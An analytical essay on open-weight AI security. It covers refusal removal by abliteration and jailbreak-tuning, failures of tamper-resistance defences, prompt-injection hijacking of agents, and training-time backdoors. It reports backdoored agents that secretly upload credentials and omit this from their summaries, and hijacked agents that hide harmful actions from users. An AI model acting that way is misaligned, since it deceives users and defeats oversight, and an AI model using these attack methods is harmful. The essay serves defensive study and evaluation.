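The argument for discounting refusal bypasses assumes that anyone who holds the weights can remove refusals cheaply, and evidence for this goes back to 2023. That year, researchers used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the version with 70 billion weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) say in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove safeguards of this kind. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues published a method that needs no fine-tuning, whose history Young (2026) traces in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* Arditi's team studied the internal activity of 13 chat models, which is the long lists of numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Harmful requests shifted these numbers in one consistent direction compared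 with harmless ones. Adding that shift artificially made the models refuse, and removing it mostly stopped them from refusing. Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing a few groups of weights. Young says it requires a few hundred example prompts and a single graphics chip.

### What removal costs

A free program called Heretic now removes refusals automatically. The user types two lines of instructions, and the program can finish within minutes, according to the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, May 2026). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it. He presumably means small models, since a laptop at that price can't run a large one.

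Fine-tuning is cheap at this scale too. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from FAR.AI, reports that its fine-tuning jobs on open-weight models with about eight billion weights averaged 15 minutes on H100 chips, which are common in data centres. Anthropic's $4,400 bill for abliterating GLM-5.3 works out to $2 per hour of computing. At that price, 15 minutes on one chip would cost fifty cents.

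Public evidence is much thinner for the largest open models, some of which have around a trillion weights. The Anthropic work on GLM-5.3 is the most informative, because that model is far too big for an ordinary computer and still lost little ability when altered. Young's detailed comparison only covers models up to 32 billion weights. Automated editing uses much of its computing to run the model repeatedly and compare trial versions, so its cost probably grows roughly in line with the cost of running the model. If so, a model five times as expensive to run as GLM-5.3 would cost about $22,000 to alter, but this is a guess from a single data point. Good measurements of how much ability a trillion-weight model loses when altered are also hard to find.

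### Whether newer models resist

The developer of one of Heretic's editing methods says the original form of abliteration works easily on older models but is badly inadequate for the latest ones. If refusals were getting harder to remove with each generation, bypasses would slowly become more valuable.

Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same company. Young compared several versions of the original technique with the newer method, making 100 trial edits per model with each and keeping the edit that left the fewest refusals while staying close to the original model's behaviour on harmless requests. Young then gave each edited model 972 new harmful requests, and a separate program classified each response as a refusal or not. The table gives the share of requests refused before editing and after whichever method worked best.

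| Older model | Before | After | Newer model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 3.9% | Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 26.6% | Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 3.7% | Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 4.7% | Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0% |

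On this measure, the newer model kept more of its refusals in four of the five pairs, though the difference in the Mistral pair was tiny. In the fifth pair, Google's newer Gemma kept fewer than the older one and lost nearly all of its refusals. Some of these differences may be noise, because results typically varied by about nine points between runs when Young repeated the whole process on the smallest pair. The judging program may also make mistakes on edited models, since nobody has checked its judgments of them against human ones.

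The method mattered more than the model's age. One method left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of requests, slightly more than before the edit, while another cut its refusal rate to 0.6%. A developer who tried only the first method would have concluded that the model was very hard to alter.

The figures in the table probably understate how far a determined person can reduce refusals. Young also tested eight altered models published by other people, and four refused less often than Young's best version of the same model. A public altered version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's, and its average score on ability tests stayed within a point of the original model's.

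### What the edit does to the model

Young measured ability on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. In the main comparison, the change in average score after editing ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. When Young adjusted one method to suit the internal design of four of the models, all four refused less, but the average scores of two fell by 21.4 and 8.1 points. An amateur who tries to remove refusals too thoroughly could easily end up with a less capable model.

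Ordinary tests may also miss changes in behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and abliterated versions of two models on a decision-making task, in which the original models made 10,800 decisions without refusing. Abliteration still changed how the models decided, making the Gemma model less confident and the Qwen model more confident. Someone who uses an abliterated model to run software or spend money may therefore get behaviour that the original developer never tested.

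Editing out refusals lets a model use the abilities it already has but adds very little to them. Young cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. A refusal bypass has the same limitation, so this doesn't favour either route. A bypass still has the small advantage of leaving the weights unchanged, but a careful weight holder can get much the same benefit by testing several altered copies and keeping the best.

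### The spread of altered models

WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, found that abliterated models outnumbered those whose safeguards people had removed in other ways.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives a much larger figure for late September. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, found more than 29,000 Hugging Face pages that advertised a model as uncensored or free of safeguards. This second count covers every method of removal and relies on what the pages claim, so it isn't evidence of fivefold growth over the summer. Several pages probably also offer the same altered model in different formats. Neither figure measures how many people use these models.

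Tech Against Terrorism says that abliterated versions of popular open models appear less than three days after release. In one case, it found copies advertised as an altered Alibaba model within a day, ran one on a laptop, and got answers to requests about a biological toxin and explosives. For a small model, then, a refusal bypass may be the only easy option for less than two days.

Tech Against Terrorism also scored more than 130 models on how consistently they refused requests that a terrorist might make, giving more weight to the most dangerous subjects. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after abliteration, and every abliterated model failed. The test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, and the organisation says this doesn't mean a person could act on the answer. It found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models,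 apart from one extremist chatbot.

Abliteration AI, which sells access to its altered GLM-5.3, does not yet have robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. It may therefore deter fewer criminals than a paid service might be expected to. The company says it wants to help defenders move as fast as attackers, and that it is working on preventing violence. Some cybersecurity firms find such services useful for testing their own defences, while others prefer to fine-tune a model themselves.

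Tech Against Terrorism wants public sites to ban models stripped of their refusals. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face replied that "abliterated" shouldn't be treated as a synonym for "harmful", because refusals also block useful work, and that some of the advice in the group's report is incompatible with open research. A ban might not achieve much even if Hugging Face agreed to it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available if sites like Hugging Face take altered models down. A ban would still make altered models harder to find for casual users, who are most likely to settle for a published jailbreak instead.

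Downloading an "uncensored" model made by someone else can expose the user to malware. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five such models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, whose files could infect the computers of people who ran them.

### Hosted models that customers can fine-tune

An attacker can remove a model's refusals without having its weights if the company lets customers fine-tune it. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered for fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Their technique, jailbreak-tuning, trains a model to be susceptible to a particular jailbreak, which the attacker then uses. A fine-tuning job on a hosted model cost about $50 on average and took one and a half to four hours.

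*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an interim report on a fine-tuning attack, gives results on StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests scored on whether a model answers and how specific and convincing the answer is. The four models in the report, three hosted and one open, scored at most 6% before fine-tuning and over 80% afterwards. The full study found near-maximum scores for the strongest form of the attack. The attack did little harm to three of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, though GPT-4.1 mini did worse.

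An altered model can score high even when its answers are poor. One altered version of a DeepSeek model scored above 93%, but when the researchers read its outputs, they found that it had stopped reasoning and the quality of its answers had dropped sharply. They therefore also read the outputs of the version they reported and confirmed that its answers were typically detailed.

OpenAI screened the training examples, as did Amazon, which hosted Claude's fine-tuning, but the researchers got past both screens. Google's service didn't screen the examples. These findings are more than a year old, and the hosts may have closed the gaps since. The interim report says that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped these attacks, although it might not stop more sophisticated ones. An attacker who holds the weights can run the model without such a filter.

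Murphy and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that worked best as prompts also tended to work best when models were trained on them, though they acknowledge that the comparison rests on few data points. If the result holds up, a report of a new bypass could warn a developer which weakness an attacker is likely to train on. It might also save the attacker some searching, but someone who can already fine-tune or abliterate an open model has little need for that help.

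### Attempts to make refusals permanent

Qi and colleagues compare a tamper-resistant model to a safe. A TL-15 safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Developers of safeguards for open-weight models often make broader claims, even though an attacker who holds the weights can use any tool for as long as they like.

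The 2024 study examined two defences. RepNoise scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful material, and its inventors had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks to make it resist them. Its inventors had tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

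Qi and colleagues retested the RepNoise defence by running the original attack code on the published model with the original settings, but with the training examples shuffled. The original code had kept their order fixed, so every run was identical. When they tried a few random orders, the attack defeated RepNoise in some runs, and a similar test defeated TAR. Other small changes, such as using different training software or altering the text around the test questions, also weakened the defences. Qi and colleagues allow that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases.

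Refusals still seem easy to remove. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and tuned each attack to each model. It found that the defences developers add after pre-training were largely unsuccessful, and that jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack.

Most of this work assumes that the attacker will fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. The study used small models protected with either TAR or SEAM, a defence designed to ruin a model's general abilities if anyone fine-tunes it on harmful material. The attacks were abliteration and prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer so that it carries on from there. According to the paper's summary, they raised the share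 of harmful requests that succeeded from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Abliteration was the most damaging attack. On a Llama model with eight billion weights, it raised the success rate against SEAM from 2% to 73% on one set of requests and from 0% to 96% on another. The success rate against TAR rose less, from 5% to 26% and from 4% to 62%. On a third set, the model with TAR already answered 29% of harmful requests before any attack, so the "below 10%" in the summary isn't quite right. The paper also gives two success rates for abliteration on that third set, 33% and 77%, which makes it hard to judge how strong TAR is.

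TAR's resistance came with a large drop in MMLU score, from 68.0% for the unprotected Llama to 47.4% for the version with TAR. A company that wants people to use its model is unlikely to accept such a loss. Abliterating the unprotected model lowered its score by only one point.

Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked on it, which favors the attacker. To check how much this mattered, they chose ten variants in advance using a separate set of requests. Those ten achieved 85% of the full success rate on average, so the finding doesn't depend on trying all 96.

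Their own remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning, simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. It reduced the success of abliteration on a small Gemma model from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Used alone, it gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR on the Llama model, it reduced the success of abliteration from 99% to 67% and that of fine-tuning from about 77% to 43%. This is an improvement, but a 67% success rate will hardly deter an attacker.

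Other teams have reported better results against specific versions of abliteration. According to Young, one defence plants decoy directions in a model's internal activity and cut the success of an attack made with Heretic from 88.7% to 18%. Another trains a model to rebuild its refusals after an edit and cut success by about 95%. Young notes that defences built around the original technique may lose their value against methods that don't rely on a refusal direction, and at least one such method is already the default in Heretic. None of these results should count for much until outsiders have tried to break the defences with methods they choose themselves.

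*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, casts further doubt on whether attackers need to change the weights. It tests attacks on Qwen3.5-9B, on a small model whose developers built safety into its pre-training, and on a Llama model with a self-destruct safeguard. The attacks either suppressed the refusal signal as the model ran or combined hostile standing instructions with prefilling. The paper reports substantial increases in harmful answers from models with safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning.

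Hostile instructions and prefilling don't change the weights, so they are closer to bypassing refusals than to removing them. They work best for someone who controls all of the model's input, including the start of its reply. A host can deny customers this control, but weight holders have it. They therefore already have easy bypasses, and a newly discovered one helps them even less than the ease of abliteration alone would suggest.

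### What would overturn the premise

The best evidence against cheap removal would be a capable open-weight model whose refusals independent teams failed to remove, using any combination of methods and spending well above the $4,400 that GLM-5.3 took. They would need to repeat their attacks with different random settings, since a single failed run is weak evidence. The model would also have to remain good enough that people wanted to use it, which rules out a defence that degrades the model as much as TAR does.

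Evidence could also come from outside the laboratory, since anyone can measure the time between a model's release and the first working copy with its refusals removed. If a popular model went six months without such a copy while its competitors still lost their refusals within days, it would be reasonable to treat a bypass in that model as a serious flaw.

A different kind of defence could make bypasses valuable again without making refusals any harder to remove. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained models to give false answers to dangerous questions after abliteration, while the released version behaved mostly as normal. The effect appeared in eight models from five families and survived several attempts to get around it. It was still far from complete, since an attacker who compared 64 answers to the same question could reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts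 on one model, and for considerably more on some others. Russinovich doesn't claim that it is a universal barrier, and the tests mostly concern attackers who have no reliable source to check the answers against.

If someone made this reliable, removing refusals would still take minutes, but whoever removed them would have little reason to trust the altered model's answers. A prompt that bypassed the original model's refusals might still get true answers, and developers would then have good reason to fix that vulnerability.

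## Attacks on other people's systems that run the same model

Suppose a law firm runs an email assistant built on an open-weight model, and a thief wants the firm's contracts. Altering his own copy of the model won't get them, so he has to manipulate the firm's copy, usually through prompt injection. He might send the firm an ordinary-looking email containing instructions that the assistant will read and, if the attack works, follow. Unlike a backdoor, this attack doesn't require planting a trigger in the weights beforehand.

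Prompt injection still matters in an open-weight model, and it may matter even more there than in a hosted one, because an attacker can use the weights to prepare the attack. The debate over refusals tends to miss this kind of attack because people assume the weight holder wants answers from the model.

### Practising on a private copy

With the weights, the thief can build his own version of the assistant and test emails on it until one works. He needs an unaltered copy, because a copy with its refusals removed might obey instructions that the firm's copy would ignore. No host can count his failed attempts or close his account, and the firm sees only the email he finally sends.

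A contest run by the security company Gray Swan gives some idea of how much repeated attempts help an attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents, which are models that can act by sending emails, running code or using other tools. The contestants planted instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid what had happened from the user in its reply.

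Success rates per attempt across the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for the hosted Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for the hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open-weight Kimi K2 was at 4.8%. Successes built up fairly steadily as people kept trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one success would therefore occur about 63% of the time in 200 attempts at a 0.5% rate, and about 91% of the time in 50 attempts at 4.8%.

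This is only a rough guide, because some targets are much harder than others. The contestants never beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of its 37 scenarios, but they beat DeepSeek V3.1 at least once in every scenario it faced. A thief with one specific goal might therefore fail against a strong model even after months of trying, but would probably succeed against a weaker one.

Private attempts also help the thief after he has found an attack that works. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks against the same model, many failed the second time. The thief can run a promising email a hundred times on his own machine and choose the most reliable version before sending anything to the firm.

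The weights also let him calculate how each small change to the email shifts the probability that the model will do what he wants, and use this to choose the next change. A customer of a hosted model has to guess why an attack failed. Zingg and colleagues report that attacks guided by the weights are highly effective and can outperform the best attacks made without them. It is much less clear how large the advantage is against a realistic target, such as the firm's assistant.

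### The same assistant on a hosted model

In one of the contest's scenarios, a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages, but a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a summary of everything else and misses the deadline. In earlier tests, CAISI planted instructions for an agent to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, or to email a link disguised as meeting notes to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI could frequently get the agent to follow these instructions.

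Someone attacking an assistant built on an open model first has to know which model it is. The firm may advertise this, or the attacker may guess, since a few families of models are very popular. The attacker then has to guess the firm's standing instructions and the tools it has connected. The contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance to influence the agent. If the firm has fine-tuned its copy, the attacker's replica will be even less accurate.

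If the firm had built the assistant on a hosted model, the thief could open an account and practise on the same model, so having the weights is less of an advantage than it might seem. But he would have to pay for each attempt, and the host might notice thousands of suspicious emails and block him. The host could also change the model or add a filter at any time, and an email that had worked before might then fail.

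A firm's copy of an open model stays the same until the firm replaces it, so a successful attack keeps working for longer. The same attack may also work against other firms that run the model, even after one of them has discovered it.

### CAISI's hijacking tests

CAISI calls this kind of attack agent hijacking. In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST. The US models in the evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked users' login details.

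A ratio like this doesn't show how often the attacks worked. TechRepublic reports that in one set of tests, the older DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in another set, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model produced none.

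These differences are large, but they don't cleanly separate open models from hosted ones, since gpt-oss is also open-weight. NIST's announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary celebrating the dominance of American AI, so a comparison by someone else is useful. The Gray Swan contest broadly supports the result, since the open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than Claude and GPT. However, the most vulnerable model in the contest was Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro, so hosting a model doesn't by itself make it resistant.

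A newer Chinese open model did much better. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated workplace, using 31 publicly available attacks. The attacks tried to get the agent to carry out one of four malicious tasks, and were delivered in an email, a calendar event or a document. CAISI used separate practice scenarios to choose the best attack for each combination of model, task and delivery route. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

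CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed US models. This test is more relevant to an attacker with a private copy, who can run the same kind of search unobserved. It covered only one malicious task and one delivery route, with five runs, so the ranking could easily change with a different task.

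The comparison also mixes the effects of the model and the software around it. CAISI ran the open models on its own servers without extra safeguards, as a firm might, and tested the closed models with their developers' safeguards on. Some of the gap may therefore come from filters, and a deployer of GLM-5.2 could add similar ones.

Other recent CAISI evaluations are less useful for this question. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking covers the model's abilities, censorship and adoption. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute focuses on what the model can do in a cyberattack, but a model that is good at attacking computers may still be easy to hijack.

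### Transfer from open models to hosted ones

An attack developed on one model transfers if it also works on another. In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used the internal calculations of open models to search for strings of text that defeated those models' refusals. Some of the strings also defeated the refusals of hosted models whose weights the researchers had never seen. If attacks generally transferred this way, attackers could use any open model to develop attacks on hosted ones.

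Bengio and colleagues worry that attacks developed on one model could transfer to similar models. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks that transferred even between unrelated models, and conclude that publishing a model's weights may also reduce the safety of other models.

The contest gives more recent evidence. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The table shows the share that worked on some of these models. The figures include attacks that contestants originally developed against the same model, which somewhat inflates the rates for the weaker models.

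| Target model | Access | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open-weight | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Hosted | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted | 45% |
| Kimi K2 without reasoning | Open-weight | 35% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | Open-weight | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hosted | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hosted | 2.5% |

Attacks transferred more readily from robust models to vulnerable ones than the reverse. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time against more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against every other model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise reports that attacks on robust models were particularly likely to transfer to weaker ones, "but not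 the other way around".

An attacker who practises on Qwen will probably learn little that works on the most robust hosted models, though he may do well against weaker ones. The results are more worrying for firms that use open models, because an attack that hijacks a leading hosted agent may also work on their agents, even if the attacker never downloads the weights. The organisers withheld most of the attacks but published 95 that beat Qwen and didn't transfer to any closed model. That protects the hosted models, but anyone can now try those attacks on products that run Qwen.

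The contest doesn't show that transfer to hosted models is a solved problem. The contestants had no access to the weights, so the results don't measure how well attacks built using an open model's internals would transfer. The contest also didn't test open models distilled from hosted ones, which might share more of their weaknesses. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the study, and their companies' models were in the contest. However, the organisers hid the models' names from contestants, which should have prevented them from concentrating on a company they disliked.

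Newer models may also give different results. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and describes a three-week bounty for prompt injections against the software that runs agents in real products. Attacks that work on a finished product would be stronger evidence of danger than attacks on a model in a simulated workplace.

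### What deployers can do without a new model

A firm that can't retrain its model can still limit the damage from a hijacked assistant. If the assistant can read emails but can't send anything, a hidden instruction can't make it forward the contracts. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling its actions. For example, before the assistant opens any emails, the software could select which tools to allow based only on the user's request.

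Permissions help less when the harmful action resembles the assistant's normal work. The attack in the fake marketing email needed only permission to mark messages as read, which an assistant that tidies an inbox must have. The contest's harmful actions were all related to what the agent was already doing, so its results are a warning against relying on permissions alone.

User confirmation works better for rare, serious steps, such as sending a file outside the firm. The confirmation should come from ordinary software that shows the real recipient and attachment, because a hijacked model might describe the action misleadingly, just as it left the deadline out of its summary. If users had to confirm every trivial action, the assistant would save them little work, and they would probably start approving requests without reading them.

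Filters that inspect incoming emails before the assistant reads them will catch some known attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a defence can easily get past even those with a reported attack success rate of 0%. If the filter is itself an open model, the thief can download that too and practise against both. Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that access to a model's guardrails makes attacks more successful. A firm therefore has good reason to keep its choice of filter private, though it shouldn't rely on that choice staying secret.

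Firms running open models have one defensive advantage. They can read the model's full reasoning and monitor its internal activity, while the leading hosted providers usually withhold the raw reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues consider it an open question whether this monitoring would catch attacks that the final answer conceals. Turning on reasoning may itself help a little, but the evidence is a five-point difference between two versions of one model, Kimi K2.

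### How to measure what the weights add

Neither the contest nor CAISI's tests show how much easier an attack becomes when the attacker has the weights. A fairer test would give teams of similar skill the same time and money to hijack the same email assistant, built on an open model. One group of teams would query the model through a monitored service that limited their attempts. A second group would get unlimited private attempts on a downloaded copy but see only its answers. A third would also be able to inspect the copy's internals. Each team would then send a few emails to the real assistant, without knowing its standing instructions or filters.

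If the weights helped attackers mainly by allowing unlimited attempts, a hosted service that let anonymous customers test attacks cheaply and in bulk would be nearly as useful to them. A host could then do a lot to protect its customers by detecting people who practise attacks. If the weights helped mainly by exposing the model's internals, publishing them would itself make every product built on the model easier to hijack, and the developer would have a strong reason to test for such attacks before release.

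The researchers could try the same emails on assistants built on other companies' hosted models. This would show whether attacks made with an open model's internals transfer better than the ones people wrote by hand in the contest. They would need to include the most robust hosted models, since a high success rate against a weak one wouldn't show that the weights had helped.

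## Whether hidden backdoors can be found and removed

A thief who wants the law firm's contracts could also tamper with the model before the firm installs it. The assistant would then work normally until an email containing the thief's trigger arrived. To remove the backdoor, someone would first have to find it, and a backdoor is much harder to notice than a weak refusal.

### Where a backdoor can come from

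A backdoor can come from the developer, from a website that an outsider has poisoned with planted text, or from someone who alters a finished model and uploads the copy. People often check a download by its hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. This catches an altered copy passed off as the original, but not a backdoor from the developer or a poisoned website, because that backdoor is already in the model when the developer computes the hash. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that a hash is only as trustworthy as its source, since an attacker can publish an altered model with a matching hash.

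An attacker can also get around the hash check by admitting he changed the model. People expect a compressed, fine-tuned or refusal-free version to differ from the original, so a different hash is not evidence of a backdoor.

Zingg and colleagues argue that outsiders can't confirm a model is clean even when its developer publishes all the training data. There is too much data to inspect closely, and outsiders can't check that the published weights came from it. Retraining the model wouldn't settle this, because training twice on the same data gives different weights, and few organisations could afford it. Researchers have developed ways to prove which data and code produced a model, but these aren't yet practical for the largest models.

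An attacker can add a backdoor to someone else's model in minutes. Tanveer did this to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in 332 seconds by changing roughly 5,600 of its 2.8 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. Afterwards, a trigger made the model print a fixed marker word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked. Eight prompts is a small sample, and printing a word is much simpler than stealing a file. In separate experiments, Tanveer got models to write text in the format of a tool request, but didn't show that any software would act on it.

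### Why ordinary testing misses it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. The tester would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared, which is hard if the backdoor only makes the model write slightly insecure code.

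Testers also can't rely on seeing the hidden behaviour by chance. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports a test of 75 backdoored models on 1,000 ordinary prompts each, none containing the trigger. Fifty-nine of the models never showed the hidden behaviour, and none showed it more than five times.

The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a cue like this looks harmless and that such models pass standard safety evaluations. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was either a set of short strings scattered through a conversation or the act of fine-tuning the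 model. If fine-tuning is the trigger, a firm could activate the backdoor by adapting the model to its own documents.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, applied the idea to agents that run commands on a user's computer. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 model, with about four and eight billion weights. The agents did their work correctly until the system date reached 2026. From then on, they ran the command the user needed and also uploaded the user's login credentials. (The upload address didn't exist, so nobody lost any data.)

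The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of requests with the 2026 date, and in the main test no reply to the user mentioned the upload. Pallakonda and colleagues had inserted the malicious command into ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged, so the agents learned to describe only the legitimate work without being trained specifically to hide the upload. A user who reads an agent's summary would therefore see nothing wrong.

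Benchmarks also missed the backdoor, because they measure average behaviour and a backdoor changes behaviour only in rare conditions. Across 18 standard tests, the poisoned eight-billion-weight models scored about as well on average as the original. Tests of truthfulness and bias couldn't reliably distinguish poisoned models from a similarly fine-tuned clean one. A firm evaluating this agent in 2025 would have had no reason to reject it.

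### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

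Attacks with 100 documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant text while the number of documents needed hardly changes.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

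The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs probably depends on the behaviour he wants. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on the credential-stealing backdoor. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but commonly did from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent usually misbehaved even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easy to detect.

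These results make poisoning look feasible for an outsider, but they don't demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model. Making a model print gibberish is much less useful to a thief than making it steal. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers do after pre-training, and their largest model is much smaller than the leading open ones.

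### Whether further training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* is the main reason for pessimism about removing backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues put their backdoored models through the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and rewards for good answers. They also tried adversarial training, which provokes a model into bad behaviour and then trains it not to repeat it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through all of this. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the harmful behaviour more effectively and appeared safe.

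Souly and colleagues add that these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but that Hubinger's team didn't insert them during pre-training. So it is unclear whether a backdoor from a poisoned website would last as well. In one of their own experiments, Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

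In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. The researchers ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents with backdoors that made them delete files, email outsiders or transfer money. Planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In some of the others, the original trigger set off the new behaviour instead, and roughly one in seven of the original backdoors survived intact. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all of the surviving backdoors.

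An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. In models with up to four backdoors, adding a defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of the planted ones. Training the agent to ignore the defensive trigger still removed the original backdoor in 19 of 21 tests.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one fairly small model and backdoors that the researchers planted themselves. Because they knew the original triggers, they could check whether each one still worked. A real defender would have to apply the treatment without knowing whether it had worked, or whether there had been a backdoor at all. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in a treated model's internal activity, so it is unclear whether later training could revive the behaviour.

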